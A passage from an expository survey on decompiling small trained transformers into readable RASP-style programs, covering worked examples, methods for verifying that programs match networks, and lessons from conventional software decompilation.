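The copying network has two layers with one head each. It receives a list of different numbers and a separator, and has to write the list again. Without the special treatment of markers, its program amounts to this:

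```
s1 = select(q=pos, k=pos, op=(k==q-1))
a1 = aggregate(s=s1, v=token)
s2 = select(q=token, k=a1, op=(k==q))
a2 = aggregate(s=s2, v=token)
prediction = softmax(project(a2) + bias)
```

Suppose the list is 14, 23, 6, 9, and the network has already copied the first two numbers. The first two lines store the previous token at each position:

| `token` | start | 14 | 23 | 6 | 9 | separator | 14 | 23 |
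|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `a1` | start | start | 14 | 23 | 6 | 9 | separator | 14 |

The current token is 23. The third line selects the position where `a1` is 23, and the fourth fetches the token there, 6, which is the next number to write. A special rule for the separator starts the copy, and the bias outputs the end marker when no number is left to fetch.

This is an induction head, as in the simplest Transformer Program, but this network learned it with ordinary weights. Every operation in the program matched a pattern in the library, so nobody had to interpret a heat map.

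Copying is harder when numbers can repeat and only pairs of neighbours are unique. On this task, the method found two different programs in the same training run. At step 3,300, the network used one selector to match the current token and another to match the previous one, and added their scores. By the end of training, an MLP combined three tokens into a single variable with a slot for every possible triple. Accuracy hardly changed between the two, so tracking accuracy alone would not have revealed the change.

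### Sorting by finding the next number up

The sorting network has one layer and one head. Its program has five lines, but no library pattern fits the two lines that do the sorting, a `select` and an MLP.

The matrix in the `select` has a row and a column for each number. In each row, the largest entries belong to numbers slightly above the row's own number, and the entries decrease from there. Suppose the input is 10, 15, 4, 9. The separator attends most to the smallest number, so the network writes 4. From 4 the head attends most to 9, from 9 to 10, and from 10 to 15. The average it computes still includes a little of the other numbers, and the MLP turns it into a single choice. No number in the input is larger than 15, so attention from 15 spreads out, and the MLP converts this pattern into the end marker.

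This differs from the usual RASP program for sorting, which computes each number's final position by counting the smaller ones. The network writes its answer one token at a time, so at each step it only needs to find the smallest number larger than the last one it wrote.

### Brackets up to four deep

For brackets nested at most four deep, written with a for an opening bracket and b for a closing one, the program has four lines:

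```
a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
new_a1 = element_wise_op(a1)
logits1 = project(new_a1)
prediction = sigmoid(logits1)
```

The empty selector gives every position the same weight, so `a1` holds the shares of start markers, a's and b's so far. The MLP in the second line then decides which symbols can come next. From sample inputs, Huang and colleagues worked out its rules:

- a is legal if the share of a's minus the share of b's is less than four times the share of start markers.
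- b is legal if there are more a's than b's.
- The string can end if the two are equal.

There is exactly one start marker, so its share serves as the unit for measuring the others. After `aab`, the shares are 1/4 for the marker, 1/2 for `a` and 1/4 for `b`. The difference between `a` and `b` is 1/4, which is below the limit of four times the marker's share (4 × 1/4), so another opening bracket, `a`, is legal. After `aaaa`, the marker's share is 1/5 and the share of `a` is 4/5. The difference now equals the limit of 4/5, so a fifth `a` is illegal.

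The networks for depths 2 and 12 learned less tidy versions, in which a head weights a's and b's differently and later steps have to compensate. The depth-2 program still matched its network on every tested input.

### The remaining mismatches

Anyone who relies on these programs has to accept some errors. Huang and colleagues say they chose the 90% threshold by common sense. It is stricter than it may seem, because one different prediction anywhere in an answer makes the whole input a mismatch. Two of the 22 published programs still fall below it. After learned parts were replaced, one program for the interleaved majorities dropped from 92% to 80%, and one for counting dropped from 94% to 86%. Both count as successes because they passed before the replacement.

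According to the paper, the finished program for copying gets 100% of its answers right and matches the network on 94% of inputs. But the network is at least 99% accurate at every tested range of lengths, so on the same inputs the two should agree at least 99% of the time. Presumably the paper measured some of these figures on different inputs.

Pruning a network with different values of λ mostly gives consistent programs. If the programs were unrelated, it would be hard to trust any of them. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues let readers browse the alternatives for each network in *Decompiling Transformers*. For 17 of 21 networks, every run that passed the threshold kept either a subset or a superset of the connections in the published program. Different random seeds also often gave the same program. The ten networks for the most frequent character had seven different sets of surviving connections,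 but they all gave the same program because a program does not record which layer or head performs a step.

### How much of it is code?

The library replaced 34% of the `select` operations, 30% of the `project` operations and 19% of the MLPs in the published programs with named operations. The rest are heat maps that a person has to interpret.

Huang and colleagues reply that people can still read the matrices, since every row and column stands for a token or position. The diagonal of the sorting matrix does suggest the rule at a glance. But the program contains a matrix of over 22,000 entries, and "favour the next number up" is a person's summary of them. The bracket rules are also a person's summary, and nobody has tested them in place of the MLP. A reader who guesses the wrong rule from a few samples will misunderstand the program even if it is accurate.

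### Does the test favour networks that generalise?

The networks were trained on inputs of up to 50 tokens, but a program has to match them on inputs of up to 150. A network that fails on long inputs may make erratic mistakes, which no short program will reproduce. The link between generalising and being decompilable could therefore come partly from the choice of test lengths.

Huang and colleagues checked this with six networks that were at least 99.4% accurate on training lengths but failed on longer inputs. When the programs only had to match the networks up to length 50, they could decompile three. For the other three, replacing layer normalisation with constants still reduced match accuracy to almost zero. Judging from only six networks, the test lengths seem to explain some of the decompilation failures but not all. The three new programs don't reproduce the networks' failures on long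 inputs, so they can't be used to explain them.

Huang and colleagues argue that nobody should expect to decompile networks that do not generalise, and that the failures are a finding about transformers rather than a defect of the method. But failures are hard to interpret, because there may be no short program to find, or layer normalisation may have hidden one, as probably happened with the depth-three brackets. Huang and colleagues accept that layer normalisation can hide a program but consider this uncommon. On the formal languages, it may explain the failures for up to five of 14 networks.

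Huang and colleagues give safety as a reason for the work in their summary for lay readers, because people cannot rely on a model for tasks it has not learned in a general form. The limitation matters for auditing because the method works worst on networks that get such tasks right in testing and wrong later, which are the ones an auditor would most like to read.

### An old design

All of these networks use position embeddings like GPT-2's, while current language models usually encode positions in other ways. Huang and colleagues chose the older design because the theory of length generalisation is best developed for it and because much interpretability research uses GPT-2. They add that this design includes transformers without position encoding as a special case, and that many of their programs do not use `pos`.

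That is a fair defence for a test of whether transformers learn RASP programs at all, but extending the method will take new work. The translation can separate tokens from positions because the model adds the position vector to the token vector at the start. Rotary encodings, which are common in current models, rotate the queries and keys by an amount that depends on position. The matrix between two tokens then changes with the distance between them, so a single `select` over tokens could not describe it.

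## How can we check that the program and the network agree?

A check of a decompiled program may test any of three claims: that the program gives the same outputs as the network for the same inputs (input-output equivalence), that it reproduces the network's internal steps (mechanistic faithfulness), or that it meets a specification, a precise statement of what the right output is (correctness). People often cite evidence for one of these claims as if it supported another.

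The binary adder that MIPS extracted from a recurrent network has a proof of correctness but no proof that it is equivalent to the network. Michaud and colleagues translated the Python program by hand into Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover, and added the condition that the output must equal Dafny's own ten-bit addition. Proving this for a loop requires a statement that stays true after every step. The main statement here is that the carry is 1 if at least one of the two bits just added was 1, unless those bits differed and the output bit was 1. Dafny confirmed that this holds at the start and that no step can make it false.

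Michaud and colleagues write that the proof covers "any" binary numbers, but the code fixes the length at ten bits and drops the last carry. Adding 1 to 1,023 therefore gives 0, which counts as correct.

The proof does not involve the recurrent network. The evidence about the network comes from a test batch of 65,536 examples, all of which it got right. There are 1,048,576 pairs of ten-bit numbers, so running the network on all of them would take little compute. If it got them all right, that result and the proof would together show that the program and the network are equivalent.

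A program can match its network and still get the task wrong. Lee and colleagues audited a Transformer Program that got every test example right on the histogram task. Given seven copies of 4, it correctly counts seven but answers six at every position, because its list of possible labels ends at six. The labels came from the training data, which had no example with a count of seven. The network presumably has the same limit, so changing the program to answer seven would correct the error but make it a less faithful decompilation.

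### What random tests can establish

If a program and a network disagree on a share p of inputs, the probability that n independent random tests all miss the disagreement is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when p is 3/n. So after 2,000 tests without a disagreement, we can be 95% confident that the two disagree on less than about 0.15% of inputs.

The bound applies only to the distribution that the tests came from, and repeated or closely related inputs don't count as independent tests. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) reports that a pilot dataset of 128 prompts turned out to be 16 prompts repeated eight times. A perfect score on 128 independent prompts would put the error rate below about 2.3%, but a perfect score on 16 only puts it below about 17%.

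Even a valid bound can allow errors that matter. Lee and colleagues tested a second counting network, the same size as the first, on all 335,922 lists of one to seven values drawn from six symbols. It failed on 42 of them: all six lists of seven equal values, and 36 of the 216 lists in which the most common value occurs six times. The network had a label for six, so a missing label can't explain those 36 failures.

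The error rate was only 0.0125%. The chance that 2,000 uniformly random lists would miss every failure is

(1 − 42/335,922)²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.78

It would take about 24,000 random tests to have a 95% chance of finding a disagreement, but testing seven copies of the same symbol would have revealed one immediately. L*'s equivalence queries, which Weiss and colleagues used on recurrent networks, also search for disagreements instead of relying on random tests.

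Test data also stops being an independent check once testers use it to make choices. Somani looked for a circuit that a GPT-2-sized model uses to choose between two kinds of closing bracket. The first circuit was perfect on the 256 prompts used to select it but got only 247 of 256 new prompts right. Somani added all 256 new prompts to the selection data, and the next circuit got 255 of another 256 right. A third circuit was perfect on 512 new prompts, but it contained all 144 of the model's attention heads. Most of the earlier circuits' apparent simplicity had depended on allowing rare mistakes.

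### Asking a solver

Instead of sampling inputs, we can use a solver to check whether any failing input exists. Lee and colleagues used a tool that translates a Transformer Program into logical constraints for the Z3 solver. Each position in the input becomes a variable that can hold any permitted symbol. Other constraints describe the network's attention heads, lookup tables and classifier weights, and a final one requires the output to violate the specification. Z3 then either finds a counterexample (an input that satisfies all the constraints), proves that none exists, or stops without an answer.

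The tool translates the network's weights into constraints, and a mistake in that translation could produce a false counterexample. Lee and colleagues therefore ran the Python program on every candidate. If the program's answer was right, they excluded that input and searched again, up to 20 times. A proof that no counterexample exists has no equally simple test, and it is only as reliable as the translation and the specification. For example, their specification for frequency ranking left out the order of tied values, so a program could have satisfied it and still broken ties incorrectly.

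The solver found failures that sampling had missed. One sorting program had a perfect test score but turned six copies of 3 into a 1 followed by five 3s. Retraining with more repeated values fixed all five lists of six equal values in all five runs. But the average number of failures across all 19,530 possible lists rose from 11 to about 48. Rerunning only the known counterexamples would have made the new networks look better than the old ones. Only one of about 30 retraining runs produced a network that sorted every list correctly.

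Solving time can rise very quickly with input length. For the double histogram program, Z3 took about 100 minutes to check inputs of length seven, including the start marker, but had not finished checking length eight after eight hours. Lee and colleagues then ran the Python program on all 279,936 inputs of length eight and found no errors.

Exhaustive testing needs no translation, but each additional symbol multiplies the number of inputs by six, so 16 symbols would give 2.8 trillion. It also matters whether we test the network or the program. The exhaustive results for counting and sorting come from the networks, after their choices had become definite, not from the extracted Python.

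Solvers can test equivalence as well as correctness. In another experiment, Somani fitted a small network to the behaviour of a circuit that tracks quotation marks, then searched for a short program with the same behaviour. The program matched every example in the dataset, but a solver found that it disagreed with the network on the three-symbol input `!"!`, where the program chose a double quote and the network chose a single one.

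### Why no general method is fast

Confirming that the program and the network disagree on a given input only requires running each of them once. Finding such an input is hard, even for feedforward networks whose only nonlinear operation is ReLU. Deciding whether such a network can violate a given condition is NP-complete. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern et al., 2024) proves that deciding whether two ReLU networks ever choose different classes is also NP-complete. Proving that they always choose the same class is therefore coNP-complete. Proving that their numerical outputs always stay within a fixed distance of each other is coNP-complete too.

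Recurrent networks are harder to check because they accept strings of any length. *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) studies recurrent ReLU networks that assign probabilities to strings. It proves that no algorithm can always decide whether such a network is equivalent to a probabilistic automaton. Even when the comparison is limited to a finite set of strings, it can take exponential time. These results assume exact arithmetic. On a real computer, limited precision makes the network's number of states finite, but usually far too large to list.

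Verifying transformers is also undecidable in general, according to Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*. They therefore check programs in C-RASP, the counting dialect, by translating them into Lustre, a language for embedded systems. In Lustre, every variable is a stream of values, and a C-RASP count becomes a running total:

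```
total = (0 -> pre(total)) + (if condition then 1 else 0)
```

Here `pre` means the previous value, and `0 ->` supplies the starting value. Jiang and colleagues compare two programs by giving both the same input and using Kind 2, a model checker, to prove that the programs' answers agree whenever the string ends. A successful proof covers strings of every length.

Their tool took at most 300 seconds per benchmark, including the time to find a program from examples. It cannot succeed on every pair of programs, because C-RASP equivalence is undecidable. It also compares programs with each other, not with a transformer. A decompiler could use it to prove that a shortened program behaves the same as a longer one, but would need separate evidence that the longer program matches the network.

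### Comparing two networks in step

Most work on equivalence compares two networks, usually an original and a smaller version made by pruning or rounding its weights. These methods matter for decompilation because a pruned network can be an intermediate step between the original and a program.

*ReluDiff* (2020) introduced a method that tracks the difference between two networks through both of them, layer by layer. This gives a much tighter bound on how far their outputs can differ than working out each network's output range separately. Suppose one network computes 2.00x and the other 2.01x, with x between −1 and 1. The difference is 0.01x, so it can never exceed 0.01. The separate output ranges are −2 to 2 and −2.01 to 2.01, which would allow a difference of up to 4.01.

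Teuber and colleagues developed a more precise version of this idea. On pruned networks for classifying particle jets at CERN, their method was typically more than 300 times faster than a leading general-purpose verifier. But tracking differences did not help them prove that two networks always choose the same class. When two classes have almost equal scores, a tiny difference between the networks can change which class is chosen. They instead propose a weaker condition, which requires the same choice only when a network is confident.

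This limitation affects decompilers because Huang and colleagues judge their D-RASP programs by match accuracy, which also depends on the highest-scoring token. Agreement will be hardest to prove when the top tokens have nearly equal scores.

A bound on the difference between two networks' outputs can still let us extend a proof about one network to the other. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) shows that if pruning changes each output by at most τ, it changes the gap between two outputs by at most 2τ. So if the pruned network's chosen class leads by more than 2τ throughout some region of inputs, the original network chooses the same class there.

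*MUC-G4* (2025) reuses parts of the original network's proof to verify a compressed version. Reusing the proof worked better when the compression rounded weights than when it pruned them, because pruning can change which units are active. *SimCert* (2026) aims to provide a probabilistic certificate that a compressed network behaves like the original.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies verification to circuit discovery. It joins the full model and a candidate circuit into one network that outputs both sets of scores. Each time it removes a component, a verifier has to certify that the two scores for the correct class differ by no more than a chosen amount. The certificate covers every input within a small distance of a given one, such as all slight changes to the pixels of an image, so it is much stronger than a test on a sample of those inputs. But slight changes to pixels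 have no direct counterpart in a string of tokens, because even the smallest change to a token turns it into a different symbol.

### Do the internal steps match?

Huang and colleagues call a program "causally faithful" if its outputs match the network's often enough to pass their 90% threshold. This test doesn't cover internal steps, so their evidence about those comes from building the program out of paths through the actual network. That evidence is weaker when they replace an MLP with a named function, because the function could produce the same result in a different way.

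Researchers can test internal steps more directly with interchange interventions, the swaps that Gupta and colleagues used to train the InterpBench models. Suppose a program adds three numbers in two steps:

```
s = x + y
output = s + z
```

Suppose a program computes s = x + y and then outputs s + z, and a network gives the same outputs. To test whether a certain group of the network's activations holds s, we run both the program and the network on (1, 2, 3) and on (4, 5, 6). In the program, replacing the first run's s with the second run's gives 9 + 3 = 12. We then copy the suspected activations from the network's second run into its first. If the network now outputs 12, that supports the hypothesis. If the activations held only x, the output would be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, even though the network's ordinary outputs would be the same in both cases.

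Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) turned this idea into a formal test in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*. The tester specifies which activations correspond to each variable in the program. The program is a causal abstraction of the network if every swap, for every pair of inputs, has the same effect on the program as on the network. In practice, researchers test a sample of swaps and report how often the results agree, so the limits of sampling apply here too.

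Causal scrubbing, which Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests a hypothesis by replacing activations in ways that should make no difference if the hypothesis is correct. Under the hypothesis above, the inputs (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 8) have the same s, so swapping their activations for s should not hurt the network's performance. The method makes many such swaps at once, replaces all activations that are irrelevant under the hypothesis with ones from random inputs, and then measures how much of the performance remains.

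### How these tests can mislead

Causal scrubbing usually gives an average score, so a wrong hypothesis can still do well if its errors are rare or cancel out. Interchange interventions can also mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that changing activations along one direction can produce the predicted change in output by switching on a dormant pathway that the network does not ordinarily use for the task.

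The choice of which activations correspond to which variables matters even more. A variable may be spread across many activations, so researchers often train a function to locate it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if this function can be arbitrarily complex, then under mild assumptions any network can be matched to any algorithm. In one experiment, they achieved perfect agreement with language models that still had random weights and could not do the task, so the agreement came from the function that located the variables. A successful interchange test is therefore only convincing if that function is simple, as in D-RASP, where fixed matrices link the variables to the residual stream.

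Another problem is that backup routes can let a model answer correctly without relying on the programs put into it. Somani replaced the learned attention patterns of two heads with small programs in a modified GPT-2-sized model, on the task of choosing between a single and a double closing quote. After the whole model had been retrained with the programs in place, it made every choice correctly, but removing both programs made no difference to its choices.

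The other route existed before the programs replaced the heads. Removing both heads from the original model still left 1,256 of 1,280 choices correct. Somani then froze every weight outside the program heads so that further training could not create or improve a route around them. The existing route remained, but freezing the weights made clear that this training had not produced it.

The final circuit runs from the embedding through one MLP and one program head to the output. A solver-based check proved that it chooses the right quote on all 1,280 prompts and that each of its three connections is necessary on some of those prompts. It also proved that small changes to the final residual vector never alter the choice. The proof covers only the choice between the two quotes, on these prompts, in this modified model. Somani also reports that the circuit fails on a short input outside this set.

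The proof also uses exact fractions, while the hardware running the model rounds its numbers. On the tested inputs, the scores differed by at most about one part in a hundred million, so rounding is unlikely to matter here, though it could when two answers are nearly tied.

### Proofs that use an explanation

Running a network on every input proves how accurate it is, but the proof is as long as the list of inputs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether understanding a network could make such a proof shorter. They trained small transformers with one attention head to output the largest number in a list. Four integers from 0 to 63 can form 16,777,216 different lists.

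The head attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output. In simplified form, a proof can use this as follows:

1. It groups the lists by their largest number.
2. For each group, it calculates from the weights the least attention that the largest number can receive.
3. It assumes that the rest of the attention goes to the numbers that would do the most damage.
4. If the correct answer still has the highest score, the network must be right on every list in the group. Otherwise, the proof counts the whole group as wrong.

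The proof guarantees a minimum accuracy and takes far less computation than running the network on every list. If the explanation is wrong and the head does not reliably favour the largest number, the guaranteed minimum will be low. We can therefore use the quality of the proof to test the explanation, without choosing which activations to swap.

Gross and colleagues tried 102 ways of constructing proofs on networks trained from 151 random seeds. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations gave tighter guarantees. The main obstacle was small deviations in the weights that follow no pattern. They tend to cancel out on real inputs, but a short proof has to allow for the worst case for each one, which makes the guarantee looser with every step.

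*Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) later applied the method to other small networks, which combine two reorderings of five objects. Its explanation gave a proof that ran three times faster than testing every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Explanations from earlier papers gave no useful guarantee, although those papers had supported them with experiments.

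MLPs are harder to handle. In *Modular Addition without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found an MLP whose units together approximate an integral, each contributing one rectangle under a curve. This let them bound the MLP's behaviour without checking every input.

All of these tasks have an exact specification, but most of what a language model does has none. For that behavior, a compact proof would have to bound how far the model departs from a decompiled program instead of from the right answer.

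## What does decompiling ordinary software teach?

Programmers began decompiling software in the 1960s to move programs from one type of computer to another. Today, security analysts use decompilers to study malware and to look for flaws in programs whose source code they don't have. *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation* (Shimane, Yoda and colleagues, 2026) covers 405 studies.

### From machine code back to C

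*Decaf* compares what several decompilers make of one small C function. The function takes a whole number and finds the two factors closest together, so 12 gives 4 and 3. Here is its machine code in a simplified notation:

```
        ecx = 1
        if esi == 1 go to one
loop:   eax = esi / ecx
        if eax > ecx go to next
        edx = eax * ecx
        if edx == esi go to done
next:   ecx = ecx + 1
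        if ecx != esi go to loop
one:    eax = 1
done:   memory[rdi] = ecx
        memory[rdi + 4] = eax
```

Names such as `ecx` refer to registers, the processor's own small storage slots. A conventional decompiler, such as the free tool Ghidra, works roughly as follows:

1. It splits the file's bytes into instructions and finds where each function begins and ends.
2. It translates the instructions into a notation that does not depend on the processor. This processor needs three instructions to divide, for example, and they become a single operation.
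3. It maps the jumps and looks for familiar shapes. The jump back to `loop` marks a loop, and the jump to `next`, which skips two lines, marks an `if`.
4. It turns registers and memory into variables with types. The two writes at the end are four bytes apart, which suggests that `rdi` holds the address of two 32-bit integers.
5. It writes C code, using placeholders for the names.

This is Ghidra's output, slightly condensed:

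```
void FUN_00101140(int *param_1, int param_2) {
  iVar2 = 1;
  if (param_2 != 1) {
    do {
      iVar1 = param_2 / iVar2;
      if (iVar2 >= iVar1 && iVar1 * iVar2 == param_2) goto LAB;
      iVar2++;
    } while (iVar2 != param_2);
  }
  iVar1 = 1;
LAB:
  param_1[0] = iVar2;
  param_1[1] = iVar1;
}
```

The code is correct but awkward. It needs a `goto` because the loop can end in two ways, and one of them has to skip the line that sets `iVar1` to 1.

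### What the compiler discards

The programmer had named the function `createDimensions` and its input `size`, but compilation removed both names, as it does comments and custom types. The two integers could have been an array or a structure with two fields, since both can compile to the same instructions. The compiler also moved the loop's check for whether it had reached `size` from the top to the bottom. Many source programs compile to the same binary, so no decompiler can determine for certain which one the programmer wrote.

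The binary preserves the function's exact behaviour, and conventional decompilers mostly preserve it too. Dramko, Le Goues and Schwartz (2026) point out in *Faultless* that these tools make mistakes, but usually predictable ones. For example, they may show a function returning a value when the compiler only used the return register for temporary storage.

### Guessing what is missing

A decompiler has to get names from somewhere other than the binary. *DIRE* (2019) trained a model to suggest variable names for decompiled code, and *Augmenting Decompiler Output with Learned Variable Names and Types* (2021) trained one to suggest names and types together. This can work because programmers tend to write similar code and use similar names in similar situations.

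Newer neural decompilers rewrite the whole function. One of them, LLM4Decompile, turned the example into a short loop but left out the check that the two numbers multiply to the input. The loop still returns 4 and 3 for 12, but it returns 3 and 3 for 10 instead of 5 and 2. The code is much easier to read than Ghidra's, and nothing about it looks wrong.

Decaf deals with such errors by making many attempts and checking them against the binary. It gives Ghidra's output to a 22-billion-parameter language model, which writes 32 candidate versions of the function. Decaf compiles each one and discards those that fail. If a candidate compiles to the same bytes as the original, Decaf chooses it. If none does, a second model compares each candidate's machine code with the original's and estimates how likely the two are to behave identically.

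These are the results for 1,000 functions from real projects, compiled with optimisation and stripped of their names. Edit distance measures how much the text differs from the original source, so lower is better:

| Method | Passed all tests | Identical bytes | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idioms, an earlier neural decompiler | 26.0% | 19.1% | 62.2% |
| Ghidra, with missing declarations added | 80.3% | 40.8% | 70.7% |
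| Decaf, one attempt | 59.1% | 38.0% | 59.2% |
| Decaf, best of 32 attempts | 83.9% | 70.9% | 55.5% |

The comparison with Ghidra is more informative than the rise from 26.0% to 83.9% that the paper's abstract emphasises. Only 34.2% of Ghidra's functions passed without the added declarations, but with them Ghidra came within four percentage points of Decaf. Most of Ghidra's initial failures therefore came from code that would not compile or link on its own. Decaf's larger advantages are in the other two columns.

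Decaf also relies on knowing which compiler produced the binary. Recompiling the candidates with Clang instead of GCC produced no byte-for-byte matches with the original and lowered the pass rate to 70.5%. The paper acknowledges that the test cases may also miss some errors.

Another approach is to let the language model repair its code in response to error messages. *SoK* (Kohli, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested leading methods on 45,000 samples and ranked Agent4Decompile, which uses this approach, first for producing code that compiles and behaves like the original. But repeated editing had brought no significant benefit in tests of Decaf, so the details of the feedback probably matter.

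Dramko and colleagues check a neural decompiler's output against a conventional decompiler's. Their tool, Faultless, runs both versions on symbols instead of specific numbers and tries to prove they have the same effects. It returns either "equivalent" or "unable to show equivalent", since no method can settle every case. On a realistic dataset, it finished 90.1% of its checks in under a second.

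### How researchers judge the results

Shimane and colleagues examined the evidence in 116 studies that use machine learning for decompilation. Many studies used more than one kind:

| Evidence | Studies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Single items, such as a type or name, match the original | 89 | whether the whole function is right |
| The text resembles the original source | 37 | whether it behaves the same |
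| The code passes tests when run | 25 | inputs that nobody tested |
| People or language models judge it | 21 | whether it behaves the same |
| A compiler or other tool accepts it | 18 | whether it behaves the same |
| It helps with a later task | 16 | whether it helps with other tasks |
| It passes a structural or equivalence check | 6 | anything the check does not cover |

The evidence about human readers is thin. Some of the 21 studies in the fourth row asked a language model instead of people. Of the 116 studies, four measured which version users preferred, and three measured how long a task took. Edit distance is only a rough substitute for evidence from readers, because code can differ greatly from the original and still be clear.

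Readable code may also fail to work as a replacement for the original. In *CODEFUSE-DEBENCH* (2026), the best of five decompilers scored 6.43 out of 10 for readability, and language models could repair its output into a linkable program in 65% to 74% of cases. Only about a fifth of the repaired programs reproduced any of the original program's behaviour, and 1.2% matched its printed output exactly. These rates are far below Decaf's, probably because rebuilding a whole program is harder than testing one function by itself.

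### What carries over to networks

Olah has compared binaries and networks in the most detail. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) also describes the field's goal as a complete account of a network's computation, possibly as explicit as pseudocode.

A decompiler can recover behaviour without knowing what the author intended. Decaf named the example function `get_shape` and described its input as the area of an image. The binary contains nothing about images, but the arithmetic in the decompiled code is right. This is encouraging for trained networks, which have no author whose intentions could help. MIPS, for example, recovered the rule for carrying from a network that had learned binary addition.

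Naming is a separate problem that running the code cannot solve, because names have no effect on behaviour. The last line of Decaf's correct version stores a variable called `rows` in a field called `cols`, and no test will catch this. Decaf's model even did slightly better on single attempts at real functions when their names had been removed, perhaps because it otherwise relied on the name instead of the code.

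In *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah makes the same distinction for networks. A label such as "car detector" is only a variable name, and the weights are the code that defines it. To check the label, a researcher has to trace the weights back to earlier features, such as windows and wheels, and if necessary all the way to the input.

Decompilers for ordinary software have a big advantage in training data. Decaf's model learned from more than a million pairs of decompiled functions and original source code, including the names programmers chose. No such collection exists for ordinarily trained networks, so researchers have trained decompilers for network weights on compiled transformers instead.

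A decompiled transformer can also be given the same basic test as decompiled software, which is to run the program and compare its behaviour with the original's. Olah's colleagues did something similar with a vision network when they rewrote its curve-detecting circuit from scratch, based only on their understanding of it.

But software also allows a stronger test, because researchers can check whether the decompiled code compiles to the same bytes as the original. If it does, it must take the same steps as well as give the same outputs. Trained networks have no equivalent test. Tracr could compile a correct program into weights, but those weights would look nothing like the ones training found, so researchers need interchange interventions and similar methods to compare the internal steps.

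The division of labour in software decompilation also suggests first producing a faithful but ugly program, then making it readable and checking each change against the first version. Huang and colleagues do much the same when they prune a D-RASP translation.

### Tools that stop at the weights

Some tools described as neural network decompilers solve a different problem, which is recovering a trained network from an executable file. Companies often compile networks into such files so that they run efficiently on phones and other small devices. *NeuroDeX* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) recovers these networks mainly to show that attackers could steal them.

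NeuroDeX uses Ghidra to extract the function for each network operation. It then uses a language model and information from running the file to identify each operation, such as a convolution, and its settings. Finally, it reconstructs how the operations connect and copies their weights from memory.

Li and colleagues tested 96 executables made from 12 common networks. They recovered nearly identical networks from the 88 that stored weights at full precision. For the other eight, whose weights the compiler had rounded to save space, the recovered networks averaged 72% top-1 accuracy.

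The result is an ordinary network file like the one an engineer would have had before compilation. It contains the architecture and the weights but no explanation of what the weights compute. D-RASP translation, like any other decompilation of a network, starts from this file.

### Where a network differs from a binary

NeuroDeX needs only one trivial input to observe a whole network, because every input passes through the same operations. An ordinary program has branches, and a single run may miss most of them. Finding the control flow is therefore a major part of decompiling software, but it takes almost no work for a standard network, where the hard part is working out what the numbers mean.

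Software also consists of discrete instructions, and changing one usually breaks the program or clearly changes what it does. A small change to one weight may barely affect a network's output, so a network decompiler has to select the weights that matter enough to describe. This is why Huang and colleagues need a pruning penalty and a 90% threshold, which a conventional software decompiler doesn't need.

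A processor's manual defines every instruction, and `add` means the same thing wherever it appears. A transformer's arithmetic is just as well documented, but it is too low-level to explain much. Researchers have to discover more meaningful operations, such as "find the last place this token appeared". Huang and colleagues' library of known patterns covered fewer than half of the operations in their published programs.

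A network's memory is also harder to divide into variables than an ordinary program's. Olah observes that most bytes in a computer's memory represent one thing, partly because hardware handles such layouts efficiently. Activation functions can similarly encourage a network's features to line up with single neurons, but many neurons still respond to several unrelated things, possibly because of superposition.

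### A program that nobody wrote

Analysts decompiling a binary can usually assume that somebody once wrote a readable program with the same behaviour. Faultless depends on a version of this assumption. The two functions it compares should implement the same algorithm, so each loop in one should have a matching loop in the other.

Training a network doesn't guarantee that it will have a readable structure, because training adjusts the weights only to reduce error. The shortest exact description of the network could therefore be almost as long as the list of its weights.

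Some functions have no short program. There are 2ⁿ possible tables of n yes-or-no answers, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs more than ten bits shorter than the table, so fewer than one table in a thousand can be shortened by that much. A network that had memorised random answers would almost certainly have no short program to find.

Even for ordinary software, a decompiler does not need to recover the original source. It needs to produce an equivalent program, and whether a short one exists for a network depends on what the network computes, not on how it was made. Nobody wrote a program for the network that finds the most frequent character, but Huang and colleagues found one that is three lines long. A network that gives correct answers on inputs unlike its training data must have learned some regularity, which a short program might be able to express.

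The evidence for this reply comes from small networks, mostly trained on tasks that researchers already knew how to program. Even in this setting, Huang and colleagues failed to decompile many networks, though short programs may exist for some of those too.

Ordinary binaries often contain data, such as a spelling checker's word list, which a decompiler can only copy out as a table. Similarly, a language model that has learned both grammar and telephone numbers might decompile into a few rules for the grammar and a long table for the numbers.

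## What has been read out of language models so far?

Huang and colleagues limit their claim about D-RASP to "small models trained on formal problems". A language model trained on ordinary text or code is unlikely to be one short program, because it stores many facts and does many tasks with the same weights. It may still contain short programs for single tasks, such as closing a quotation mark or adding two numbers.

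A program that can do the same task as a language model is only a hypothesis about how the model does it. In *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) wrote a program that takes one example of a text pattern from the prompt and applies the pattern to new words. They compiled it into a modified transformer, but they think it is not yet possible to determine how trained language models do this.

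### A language model with most of its weights removed

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained transformers on Python code at OpenAI while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, gradually reducing how many they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron can then use only a few slots of the residual stream, which discourages the network from spreading one concept over many slots. Most of the models have eight layers and a residual stream with 2,048 slots.

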